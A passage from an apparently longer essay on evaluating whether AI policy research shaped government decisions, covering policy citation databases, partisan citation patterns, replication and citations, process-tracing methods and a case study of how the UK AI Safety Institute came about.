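A defender of uptake can reply that reminder letters are a poor guide to AI policy because so little depends on them. A city that keeps a useless letter wastes some postage, while a mistaken AI law may hold back an industry or leave a serious danger in place. Companies with billions of dollars at stake will also pay lawyers and economists to find faults in the proposal, so a report whose recommendations survive has passed a much harder test than any nudge faces.

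This is plausible, but the experiments give it only mixed support. Brazilian officials whose municipalities had run early childhood programmes, and who therefore had more use for the findings, were willing to pay more to see the studies, but they didn't change their beliefs more than other officials did after seeing them. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely as those who could to attend the session on reminder letters and to adopt the policy. Rewarding officials for accurate predictions also didn't change their answers. The stakes in all these cases were far lower than those of a major AI law, so the defender could still be right about the cases that matter most.

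High stakes can also distort the evidence. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study by Shaoda Wang and David Yang of 633 policies that Chinese ministries first tried out in some regions. The government extended 54% of them nationwide, but the choice of regions and the extra efforts of local politicians probably biased the results available for those decisions. AI companies and institutes likewise have more reason to present their evidence selectively when a law depends on it.

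Scrutiny works best on errors that an outsider can find, such as a miscalculated cost or a conflict with existing law. It is much less useful for judging forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet. It also depends on somebody wanting to look. A large company will look for flaws in a proposal that threatens its profits, but a proposal may get hardly any scrutiny if it suits both the company and the ministry.

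## What a citation in a policy document shows

Databases now search millions of official documents for references to research, so a researcher can quickly look up how many policy documents cite her work. However, the databases miss a good deal of research and do not record why a document cites a paper.

### How databases find citations

The largest of these databases is Overton, which started in 2019. It collects documents from governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and a few other sources. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. Software scans each document for text that looks like a reference and extracts details such as the title and year. It then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a matching work with a DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that publishers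 register for an article or book. The software checks references to other policy documents against the documents Overton already holds.

By June 2025, Overton held 17.5 million documents. Murat and colleagues found scholarly references in 7.7% of them and references to other policy documents in 10.6%. The median document has no detected references of either kind, while one has 14,633 scholarly references.

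Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Science cited in policy documents* that the software can't match a scholarly publication that has no DOI. This is a serious gap for AI strategy research, much of which appears as institute reports, legal memos and blog posts. The software can still find references to a report if Overton tracks the institute that published it, because the report then counts as a policy document. It usually can't find references to an essay on a personal blog, even if the essay persuaded officials. Overton also holds only published documents, so it would have no record of a Senate aide using one of LawAI's memos on the moratorium in an internal briefing.

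Even papers with a DOI rarely get a policy citation. Fang and colleagues examined 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them by June 2020. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. Their counts imply a rate of only 0.4% for conference papers, the usual format for machine learning research. The share was also higher for older papers, at 6.5% for those from 2010 and 0.8% for those from 2019.

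Nearly all AI researchers lack policy citations. As with adoption, a missing citation is almost no evidence about quality. If policy documents cite 9% of good papers and 3% of bad ones, a missing citation has a likelihood ratio of about 0.94 (0.91/0.97).

A growing citation count can also mislead. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024) found a substantial increase in AI policy documents since 2018, so far more documents might cite a new report on AI than might have cited a 2016 report in its first years. Some policy citations come from other research institutes. Think tanks are 1,244 of Overton's 2,534 sources, although they supply only 6% of its documents.

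Despite these gaps, Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, found that citation counts in some subjects correlated well with the policy influence that academics had reported to British research funders. However, academics could report citations in policy documents as influence, so some of the agreement comes from both measures recording the same citations.

### What predicts a citation

In journals on politics and policy, scholarly citations are the best predictor of policy citations. Dorta-González (2025), in *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, analysed 149,557 articles published between 2014 and 2023. The data came from Altmetric.com, an older service that finds fewer policy citations than Overton. The average article had 0.21 policy citations. Holding other factors constant, an increase of one standard deviation in scholarly citations was associated with an increase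 of 0.247 standard deviations in policy citations, both on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding figure was 0.089 for the average number of citations to articles in the same journal, 0.057 for mentions in the news and −0.040 for mentions on X.

Articles in journals that experts rate highly get more policy citations than other articles. But once Dorta-González controls for scholarly citations and the other factors, the relationship turns slightly negative (−0.014 for the experts' rating and −0.018 for a measure of the journal's prestige). These effects are tiny, and prestige is so closely tied to the journal's average citations (a correlation of 0.77) that a regression can hardly separate the two, so the results don't mean that officials avoid prestigious journals. More likely, publishing in a prestigious journal helps mainly because other scholars then read and cite the article.

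Dorta-González suggests, perhaps rightly, that policymakers see highly cited papers as more trustworthy, but his data fit other explanations equally well. Economists and finance ministries may both cite an article on inflation because inflation matters to both. An official may also find the article in another paper's bibliography, in which case scholarly citations lead to policy citations without the official judging the article's quality. Together, the 19 predictors in his model explain only about 16% of the variation in policy citations.

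### Cumulative advantage

Intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), cite a smaller share of research. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found that these organisations' documents had directly cited only 0.71% of the papers published since 2015. A paper had a 0.25% chance of getting a policy citation if none of its references had one, and a 30% chance if more than eight did.

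Much of this 120-fold difference must come from subject matter. A study of malaria drugs, unlike a study of black holes, will cite earlier work that the WHO has used. Adding such references just to attract policy citations is therefore unlikely to work.

The authors' track record mattered too. A paper's chance of being cited in policy exceeded 10% if at least one of its authors already had eight or more papers with policy citations. Asatani and colleagues see this as cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely. For example, an official who needs a source on flood risk may turn to a scientist her agency cited last year.

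Cumulative advantage can produce very unequal citation counts for equally good work. Suppose officials make ten citations, each to one of two equally good reports. If they choose by tossing a coin each time, one report will end up with nine or ten of the citations about 2% of the time. Now suppose that each report's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has, plus one. Every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is then equally likely, and in 4 of the 11 possible splits (36%) one report has nine or ten citations. An observer who saw a 9–1 split would probably assume that one report was much better.

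This is harder to show in practice, because a scientist with a good track record may simply keep writing good papers. Asatani and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in climate modelling. They took 2,450 papers by the 258 scientists with the most policy influence and paired each with another scientist's paper on almost the same topic. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the difference. Of the 258 scientists, 97 had co-written reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose citations are among those counted, so some of them may have helped to write the documents that cite their work.

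This comparison is weaker than it looks. The pairs were matched on topic but not on quality, and the IPCC presumably tries to recruit good scientists. The study also defined influential scientists by how much policy-cited work they had produced, so their papers would tend to come out ahead even if luck alone had decided which papers got cited.

Several organisations may also cite a paper because one of them cited it first. Asatani and colleagues found that the United Nations, the World Bank and the WHO usually cite a paper first and that smaller, more specialised bodies follow. If the smaller bodies take their references from the larger ones, five citations may reflect only one independent judgement.

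Policy influence is less concentrated in AI than in climate modelling. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists with policy citations produced 30% of the policy-cited literature. In data science and AI, 3.5% of the scientists with policy citations produced the same share, and the leading researchers didn't form a single close-knit group. A newcomer's work may therefore have a better chance of influencing policy in AI, at least until the field settles.

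### Indirect citations in AI policy

Policy documents often take research from other policy documents. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in 9,963 policy documents on AI, with over 1.6 million links to research articles. They sorted the links into four pathways by whether each link is direct or indirect and whether it is reinforced. A link is direct if the policy cites the article itself, and indirect if it cites another policy that cites the article. A link is reinforced if more than one chain of citations connects the policy to the article.

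If a ministry's AI strategy cites a paper on errors in facial recognition, it has a direct link to that paper. The link is reinforced if the strategy also cites an OECD report that relies on the paper. If the strategy cites only the OECD report, its link to the paper is indirect. That indirect link is reinforced if the strategy cites a second report that also relies on the paper.

The two indirect pathways made up about 94% of the links (44.95% and 48.83%), and the two direct pathways about 6% (3.41% and 2.81%). Links with and without reinforcement were about equally common. Cao and colleagues conclude that indirect influence is more common than direct influence, and that intergovernmental organisations are the main intermediaries.

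The 94% partly reflects how indirect links multiply. A ministry that cites one report with 200 references gains up to 200 indirect links from one footnote. The figures average roughly 10 direct and 150 indirect links per document, as one would expect if each document cited a few reports with long bibliographies. Ministry staff may never have heard of most of the articles in those bibliographies.

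Indirect links can still carry influence, since a ministry may learn of a finding through an OECD summary. But they are of little use for identifying good research, because almost all research has them. Asatani and colleagues found that 93.3% of papers connect to some intergovernmental document through a chain of citations.

### Citation by political opponents

Politics also affects who gets cited. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing records from US congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the following two-year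 term. An election can therefore raise or lower a researcher's citation count without any change in her work.

The two parties also cite different papers. Only 5–6% of the papers had citations from both sides, about half of the 12–13% that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. The gap remains without papers cited only once, which can't have citations from both sides. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, 31% had citations from both sides, against an expected 59%.

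Different priorities explain only part of this. Furnas and colleagues compare two documents on the minimum wage, one from the left-of-centre Urban Institute and one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. Together they cite 62 papers, only one of which appears in both. The Urban Institute cites several papers on how the effects of a minimum wage are distributed, while the Employment Policies Institute cites almost exclusively research on employment and labour supply. All of these papers may be sound, but a researcher whose paper appears in one of the documents can't tell whether the institute chose it for its quality or its conclusion.

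A citation should be more informative when it comes from a party that the report's conclusion embarrasses than from one it suits. Suppose the party it suits is not very selective, and cites 30% of such reports if they are sound and 20% if they are not. The opposing party would rather not cite any, but it cites 10% of the sound ones because they are hard to ignore, and 2% of the unsound ones. A citation from the friendly party then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one from the opposing party has a ratio of 5. If a report starts with a 20% chance of being sound, a friendly citation raises this to 27%. Citations from both parties, if independent, raise it to 65%.

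*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence for this idea. Furnas and Wang found that 6.7% of papers had citations from both sides, compared with an expected 14.1%. Scholars cited these papers 63 times as often as the average paper in the same field, compared with about 35 times as often for papers that only one side cited. The bipartisan papers were also older and less likely to be preprints, so researchers had more time to examine them. Most of these differences remained substantial when Furnas and Wang compared papers on nearly the same topic.

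However, scholarly citations measure attention, and a widely noticed paper has more chances to be cited by both sides. Furnas and Wang also assign each congressional document to the party that controls the committee, but hearing records include witness statements, so a paper cited by a Democratic witness at a Republican-led hearing would count as cited by Republicans. Opponents may also cite a report to attack it. If the opposing party in the example cites 10% of the sound reports to concede a point and 10% of the unsound ones to refute them, its citations have a likelihood ratio of 1.

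Citation by both sides is therefore probably a better sign of quality than citation by one, provided someone checks what each side used the paper for. It is also rare in AI policy. Computer science papers had only 20–25% of the bipartisan citations that Furnas and Wang would expect if party made no difference, one of the lowest rates of any field.

### Whether cited research is more often right

Policy documents disproportionately cite papers that are prominent among researchers. Furnas and colleagues call a paper a "hit" if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 48% of the papers that only Democratic committees cited and 44% of those that only Republican committees cited. Since hits are 5% of all papers, the likelihood ratio is between about 15 and 18, far higher than any ratio for adoption in the American cities. A citation by a congressional committee is therefore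 strong evidence that other scholars cite the paper heavily, but it is evidence that the paper is right only if prominent papers are right more often.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, give a reason to doubt this. They looked at 80 papers, from psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*, whose experiments other researchers had repeated. An experiment counted as replicated if the new result pointed in the same direction and was statistically significant. By the end of 2019, papers that failed this test had on average 153 more scholarly citations than papers that passed, or about 16 more per year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to papers with interesting results, which then attract more citations.

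A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), criticizes the press release for turning this into "153 times more". The post also quotes Carol Ting's more serious objection that a replication without a statistically significant result does not prove the original finding false. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy instead measured the size of the new effect relative to the original, the relationship was weaker. A full replication was associated with 85 fewer citations than a complete failure, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

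A reader of the post suggests that replicators may pick papers that are both famous and surprising. Surprising findings fail more often, so this could distort the relationship between fame and failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy anticipated this and used three projects with objective rules for selecting papers. But they acknowledge that in the pooled data, without adjustment, papers with weaker replications have slightly fewer citations, not more. Adjusting is reasonable, because 62% of the experiments from *Nature* and *Science* replicated, compared with 39% in psychology, and papers in those two journals also attract more citations. Still, the result is not very secure, because its direction depends on the adjustment.

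The safest conclusion is that citations in psychology do not predict whether a finding replicates (*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*). If so, their likelihood ratio for replicability is close to 1, and a funder can learn little about whether the work is right from the strong link between policy citations and prominence.

Citation counts might become a better measure of quality over time if researchers stopped citing papers after others found problems in them, but this happens slowly at best. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a large sample of citations made after papers had failed to replicate. They found that only 12% mentioned the failure, and they saw no significant change in the citation trend. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate and found an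 average decline of 14%. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters and Fiala) studied critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. The comments had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when they identified substantive problems. In many cases, though, the critics and the original authors still disagreed about whether the paper's contribution held up.

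These results all concern citations by scholars, but officials probably repeat some of the scholars' mistakes, since scholarly citations were the strongest predictor of policy citations in Dorta-González's data. Officials might still be more careful, because they have to deal with the policy's consequences.

Experts who looked at the papers were much better than citation counts at predicting which findings would replicate. Before the replications, researchers in each field bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. Papers they expected to fail had more citations than papers they expected to succeed. This suggests that a funder would learn more about a report's soundness by asking a few specialists to judge it than by counting its citations. This applies only partly to AI strategy, because specialists there have had much less feedback to learn from.

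### Reasons for citing a work

A citation count gives every reference the same weight, whatever the reason for it. If four government reports cited Righetti's estimate of the risk from bioterrorism, Overton would record four policy citations, even if each report used the estimate differently. One might use it as evidence, to calculate whether mandatory screening of DNA orders is worth the cost. A second might list it in the introduction as background, along with a dozen other studies of AI and biology. A third might add it for show, in a footnote to a decision that the minister made months earlier. A fourth might argue that the estimate is far too high.

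Only the first report relied on Righetti's reasoning, and its authors had some reason to check it. The background citation shows that somebody knew of the study and thought it relevant, and the decorative one shows that the study looked respectable. The hostile citation shows that the study was prominent enough to need an answer, and if the criticism is correct, the citation is evidence against the study. It still adds to the study's citation count, just as a policy document that cites Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on debt as a warning about spreadsheet errors adds to that paper's count.

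Formal references are a poor record of what the authors used, even in medicine, where one would expect research to matter most. *From Evidence to Impact* examined clinical guidelines for diabetes and found many "token" citations, in which a work is listed in the references but not credited in the text, and many "hidden" ones, in which a work is credited in the text but has no formal reference. A database that relies on formal references would count the token citations and miss the hidden ones.

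Scholars, too, sometimes cite sources for decoration. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* states that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers, and that Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflect a work's usefulness more than its quality. The paper is a study of a different question, and its claim about persuasion probably goes too far, since scholars, like politicians, persuade better with sources that withstand criticism.

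Nobody seems to know how policy citations divide among the four reasons. Furnas and colleagues leave open whether members of Congress and think tanks cite science because they learned from it or because it helps their case. They found that the gap between the parties was no larger on highly politicised issues, where one would expect more posturing. This counts somewhat against the view that the citations are mostly for show.

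The question is easier to answer for a single researcher. Somebody can read all 14 of her policy citations in an afternoon and judge whether each document's argument would be weaker without her work. If the recommendation would be equally well supported, the citation was background or decoration. Even when the argument depends on her work, the text may not show whether the authors read her report before or after they made up their minds.

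## Tracing whether research caused a policy

To find out whether a report changed anyone's mind, an evaluator has to look beyond the finished policy, at drafts, emails and the memories of the people involved. Most methods for this come from political science and the evaluation of aid programmes. Think tanks have borrowed some of them, with limited success. Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed think tanks around the world for *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (2023), and none claimed to have a measurement system that it found useful in every respect. One reason is that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to isolate the influence of one publication or institute among many. Bressan and Hoxtell call this the "attribution problem".

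### Why sole credit is so hard to show

Suppose a country passes a law on AI testing because a minister wanted one, a scandal made it urgent and a research institute had a workable draft ready. If the law needed all three, an evaluator who asks only what would have happened without each one would give each full credit, for a total of 300%. If two institutes had sent the ministry almost identical drafts, the law would still have passed if one of them had sent nothing, so the same evaluator would give neither institute any credit.

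*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) avoids both problems by treating research as one part of a "causal package". Research contributed to a result if the package was enough to produce it, or at least likely to, and the research was an essential part of the package. By this standard, the minister, the scandal and the draft all contributed to the law. If there were two drafts, the one the ministry used contributed, even though the other would have worked as well. A contribution in this sense therefore doesn't show that the world would be different without the institute, which may be what a funder most wants to know.

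### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne introduced contribution analysis in 2001. His *Contribution analysis* (2008) recommends it for programmes that evaluators can't practically test with an experiment. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* explains the steps and describes an evaluation of whether the work of two forestry research centres, CIFOR and CIRAD, had made forest management more sustainable in six Congo Basin countries.

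An evaluator first chooses a causal question that she can hope to answer, such as whether the research made an important contribution, rather than how much of the change it caused. She also decides how confident she needs to be and checks that the causal claim is plausible. For example, a single short paper is unlikely to have reformed the timber industry of six countries.

She then draws a theory of change, a diagram of the steps by which the research is supposed to have led to the result. It includes the assumptions behind each step and other forces that might explain the result. The forestry evaluators' diagram showed five routes from the research to better management and included the efforts of international NGOs.

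Next she gathers the existing evidence for each step and writes a "contribution story", an account of how the research made a difference. She looks for the story's weakest links, asks who disagrees with it, and compares it with rival explanations. For example, timber companies might have changed their practices because foreign buyers demanded it. She then collects new evidence where the story is weakest, revises it, and repeats the process if necessary.

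The forestry evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and did three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most to national management standards and to the criteria that timber companies must meet for certification. A steering group, several researchers and a separate reviewer checked their work. The conclusion is useful because it is specific enough for a sceptic to search the standards for the passages that supposedly came from the research.

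According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, a good contribution analysis moves back and forth between theory and evidence until the initial theory has become the explanation. This repeated revision lets evaluators learn as they go, but a theory that they adjust after every awkward finding may end up compatible with any evidence. The group also found that its own evaluators had underused the method or applied it inconsistently. Its *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, which came out of workshops in 2025, acknowledges uncertainty about what the method involves and how to judge its quality.

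### Episode studies

Episode studies by the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a London think tank, start from a policy change and work backwards, which reverses the usual direction of research. BetterEvaluation explains that following research forwards probably exaggerates its importance. Someone who follows a paper from meeting to meeting will learn little about the meetings where nobody mentioned it.

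The researcher chooses a clear policy change and builds a timeline of the decisions, documents and events that led to it. She then uses interviews, published accounts and workshops to find out why each decision went the way it did, and goes back to her informants when their stories conflict. She waits until this stage to assess how much research mattered compared with everything else. *Making a difference* (Hovland 2007) lists some of the questions ODI asked, such as how far political institutions and ideology limited the effect of research, and whether researchers and policymakers belonged to the same networks.

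One of ODI's studies examined the Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers (PRSPs). In September 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began requiring these papers from poor countries that wanted debt relief or cheap loans. A government had to analyse poverty in its country and set out a plan to reduce it. ODI asked where the idea came from and what part academic research and the two lenders' own policy research had played.

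Tracing the policy back from September 1999 soon leads to debt relief, which G7 leaders had agreed that summer to expand for the poorest countries. Booth (2001), in *PRSP Processes in Eight African Countries*, calls PRSPs "an almost accidental by-product" of that initiative. He also lists other causes, including lessons about what makes aid effective, and research had more to do with those. The debt negotiations help explain why the lenders acted in 1999, while research may help explain why they asked for a poverty plan rather than something else. Someone who started with a paper on aid effectiveness and traced its influence forwards might have reached the same policy without noticing the debt negotiations.

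Episode studies can also underrate conceptual use because, as Hovland points out, a finding may persist in government as an anecdote or catchphrase that nobody connects with the original study. They should still do better than citation counts.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, such as a war or an election result. They look for evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests for weighing this evidence. A reviewer could apply them to an institute's claim that its report led a ministry to create a unit for testing AI models.

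A straw-in-the-wind test uses evidence that fits the institute's claim only slightly better than the alternatives. For example, the minister may have spoken at the institute's conference, but ministers speak at many conferences. The claim becomes a little more likely if it passes and a little less likely if it fails.

A hoop test checks for something that must be true if the claim is true. BetterEvaluation gives the example of timing, since a cause must come before its effect. If the ministry decided to create the unit before anyone there could have seen the report, the claim is false. If the report came first, the claim is still possible, but so are many other explanations.

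A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a dated memo in which an official recommends the unit and gives the report's argument as her reason. Finding such a memo would practically confirm the claim, but not finding one would weaken it only somewhat, because most decisions don't leave one.

A doubly decisive test can either confirm a claim or rule it out, but the evidence it requires is rare. Suppose the ministry kept every draft of its plan, with comments explaining each change. If the unit first appears the day after an official read the report, and she commented that the report persuaded her, the claim is almost certainly true. If the unit was already in drafts from before she read the report, the claim is false.

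Each test has its own likelihood ratio. With some invented probabilities, a claim that starts at 50% would change as follows:

| Test | Chance of passing if the report mattered | Chance of passing if it did not | Claim after a pass | Claim after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

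Befani and Mayne leave out straws in the wind because such evidence neither confirms nor refutes anything. That seems too strict, since five independent straws of the strength in the table would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 88%. But straws are seldom independent, because several may come from the same friendship.

Collier warns that the four categories are only rough guides. In a 2019 addendum, he adds that competing explanations can be true at the same time. A memo that proves the report's influence doesn't rule out the scandal's influence, so an evaluator has to test each cause separately.

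Process tracing can also make contribution analysis more rigorous. Befani and Mayne suggest starting with hoop tests to rule out causes, then looking for smoking guns for the rest. An evaluator who writes down beforehand which findings would disprove her explanation will find it harder to change that explanation later to fit the evidence. Punton and Welle's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* describes two early uses of process tracing in development work, which examined Oxfam's contribution to universal health care in Ghana and the effect of a hunger and nutrition index on policy in Tanzania.

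### The UK AI Safety Institute

In November 2023 the British government launched the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. AI strategy researchers had proposed that governments build this kind of capacity, and some of them went to work there. An evaluator using contribution analysis would assess whether their research made an important contribution to the government's decision to create the institute, or to the work the government gave it.

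In a simple theory of change, researchers argue that governments should be able to test AI models, ministers and officials accept the argument, the government sets up a body to test them, and researchers join it and shape its work.

The researchers' argument is easy to document. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's 2021 paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposed that governments invest in the capacity to measure what AI systems can do. GovAI's profile of Jade Leung, a co-founder now at the institute, lists three related publications: the AI chapter of *Futureproof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks; *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, from May 2023; and *Frontier AI Regulation*, from July 2023.

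The government had begun to act before some of these papers appeared. In March 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in April it gave the taskforce £100 million. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The papers from May and July came after the taskforce was announced, so they fail a hoop test as causes of it, though they could have influenced the institute. The publications from 2021 came early enough to have influenced both.

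The taskforce changed during 2023. In April the government stressed that it would build up Britain's own AI capabilities, spread the use of AI in public services and make AI safe. By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused on the risks of the most advanced models. Its advisers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, whose organisation had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release. Leung joined from OpenAI that autumn.

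This shift towards risk is where research is most likely to have made a difference, but the researchers' move into government doesn't prove that it did. The government may have recruited people who worked on AI risk because it had already decided to focus on risk, which would make their recruitment an effect of the decision rather than a cause.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers called for governments to measure AI capabilities | Documented | Whittlestone and Clark's proposal of 2021 |
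| Their calls led ministers to set up the taskforce | Inferred | The calls came first, but the taskforce's original aims were much broader |
| Researchers took posts in or around the taskforce | Documented | Government announcements and Leung's career |
| These researchers turned it towards testing for risks | Inferred | Some of them arrived while its focus was changing |
| The taskforce became the institute | Documented | Government announcements in October and November 2023 |

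ChatGPT is the most obvious rival cause. The 2021 proposals had not led to a testing body when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the government announced the taskforce less than four months later. ChatGPT and the attention it brought to AI therefore explain the timing much better than the research does. They are a weaker explanation of what Britain built, because other authorities reacted differently to ChatGPT. Italy's data protection regulator temporarily blocked it, and the European Parliament added rules on foundation models to the draft AI Act.

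Ministers also had their own aims. Sunak said in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. He was due to host an international summit on AI safety in November, which was a convenient place to launch a new institute. The government said it had modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Covid vaccines, so it already had a template for bringing in outside experts quickly. The leading AI companies had also promised access to their models, which a testing body would need for much of its work.

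Research could have contributed alongside most of these causes. ChatGPT may have made ministers want to act, and researchers may have given them an idea of what to do. On the public evidence, research probably helped direct the institute towards testing models for dangerous capabilities, but the evidence that it led the government to act in the first place is much weaker. The case that research prompted the government to act would be stronger if a briefing from early 2023 had recommended the taskforce and relied on one of the 2021 publications, and weaker if an official remembered that nobody involved in the decision had heard of them.

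An evaluator's conclusion also depends on the year in which the account ends. In February 2025 a new government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on risks such as AI-assisted weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. An evaluator who stopped in 2023 might have credited the researchers with putting AI safety on the government's agenda, while one who worked backwards from 2025 would give more weight to national security and the change of government. The institute tested models under both names, so the renaming is only weak evidence against the claim that research shaped the testing.

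### Interviewees, successes and paymasters

The missing evidence in the British case would probably have to come from interviews, and people who took part in a decision have reasons to describe it inaccurately. BetterEvaluation warns that they may rewrite history after a few years, depending on whether the policy now looks like a success. Someone interviewed about the British institute today might say that it was about national security from the start.

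Researchers like to claim credit, and officials may grant it to be polite or to make a political decision look well informed. Befani and Mayne explain why praise from people with a stake in a project is weak evidence. If an official would credit a friend's report 95% of the time when it mattered and 80% of the time when it didn't, her crediting it raises the probability that it mattered from 50% to only 54%. If she says the report made no difference, the probability falls from 50% to 20%. Bias can also work the other way, since a minister may prefer to present an idea as his own.

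Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking about checkable facts, such as who sent which draft and when. Group discussions may make it worse. Hovland describes a workshop on dairy policy in Kenya where staff of a research project drew up their own project's timeline. Participants then voted on which organisations had mattered most, giving three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. Such a vote collects opinions quickly, but the totals measure each organisation's reputation among the people invited.

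Evaluators also tend to apply all three methods to successes. An episode study starts from a policy change, and an institute has little reason to commission a contribution analysis of a report that everyone ignored. Suppose an institute makes 20 proposals, a government adopts one, and an evaluator shows convincingly that the institute's research contributed to the adoption. A reader who sees only that evaluation will overestimate how often the institute's work affects policy. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing which proposals to trace before they know what became of them.

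It also matters who funds and conducts these studies. *Bridging Research and Policy in Development* reports that DFID, Britain's aid ministry, funded the project behind ODI's four case studies. One of the four dealt with DFID's own policy on livelihoods. ODI was also not a complete outsider to the PRSPs, since two of its staff discussed the new papers with the World Bank in October 1999 and wrote up their recommendations (Foster and Norton (1999), in *Report on discussions with World Bank on Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers*). The World Bank's evaluators work within the organisation they assess. Think tanks have another reason to find evidence of impact, because funders increasingly ask them for it.

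None of this proves that a particular evaluation is biased, and insiders often have access that outsiders lack. Findings that go against an evaluator's interest deserve more trust. For example, the Communication Initiative reports that John Young, presenting the lessons of ODI's work on research and policy, said that research evidence usually plays a very minor role in policymaking. ODI is a think tank that depends on influencing policy, so it has little reason to understate the role of research.

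### The dispute over attribution

Evaluators disagree about whether they should ever credit a policy change to a particular organisation, and many avoid the question. BetterEvaluation says that contribution analysis can't show that a programme caused an outcome or how much of the outcome it caused, although it also lists a 2019 paper on extending the method to give a rough idea of an effect's size.

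On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) argues that this caution has gone too far. Its author had spent two decades helping think tanks plan and assess their influence, and long taught that "attribution is a mirage". He changed his mind while reviewing the work of the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a partnership hosted by the World Health Organization. Dozens of ministers, researchers and civil society leaders told him about the Alliance's impact, and many were confident that certain policies, careers and ideas would not have developed without it. He argues that evaluators should accept such testimony from a varied group of well-informed insiders as evidence of impact, even without a control group.

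An official's testimony about why she chose one draft over another is evidence of whether research influenced the policy. She knows more about her reasons than any outsider could reconstruct. Judges and journalists would not ignore her account just because nobody had run an experiment.

But the argument relies heavily on the idea that insiders have a legitimate right to be heard. He compares them to young people from rural Peru who described their lives to a deputy minister, who could not dismiss them. A right to be heard doesn't make someone a reliable judge of cause and effect. Some of the Alliance's witnesses also belonged to a field that the Alliance had spent 20 years funding and connecting, and he counts careers its grants had helped among its successes. Their praise is the kind of evidence that Befani and Mayne consider weak.

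Insiders can judge some parts of a causal chain better than others. An official can explain why she put a clause in the draft, but she is less able to say whether parliament would have added a similar clause anyway or a rival institute would have proposed it a month later. A sensible compromise is to attribute a single step, such as the wording of a clause, to the research when several independent witnesses and the documents agree. For a whole policy, the evidence can usually support only the claim that the research contributed.

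### Having mattered and having been right

Even a perfect trace would not show whether the research was good. If every document and witness agreed that research on aid had persuaded the World Bank and the IMF to require PRSPs, critics would still deny that the papers improved anything. Bretton Woods Project's *PRSPs* (2004), for example, quotes two scholars who found the papers' content "very similar to previous adjustment packages", the economic reforms that lenders had demanded before. Levinsohn (2003) asked in the subtitle of *The World Bank's Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper Approach* whether the approach was "good marketing or good policy". Answering that question would require comparing what happened to poor people under the PRSPs with what would have happened without them, and no account of how the lenders came to adopt the papers contains that comparison.

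Likewise, even if a memo showed that ministers created the British institute because of a paper by Whittlestone, Clark or Leung, that would not show that government testing makes advanced AI safer, or that the money did at least as much good there as it would have done elsewhere.

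## Influential policy research and how it held up

It is rarely clear whether influential policy research was right, but there are exceptions. In the late 1950s American analysts forecast a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and satellite photographs later showed no such lead. In 2010 two economists reported that growth collapses when public debt is very high, but three others later recalculated their averages and found no such collapse. In 1994 the US government began selling radio licences under rules that economists had designed, and the prices were public, so anyone could check what the sales raised.

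### The missile gap

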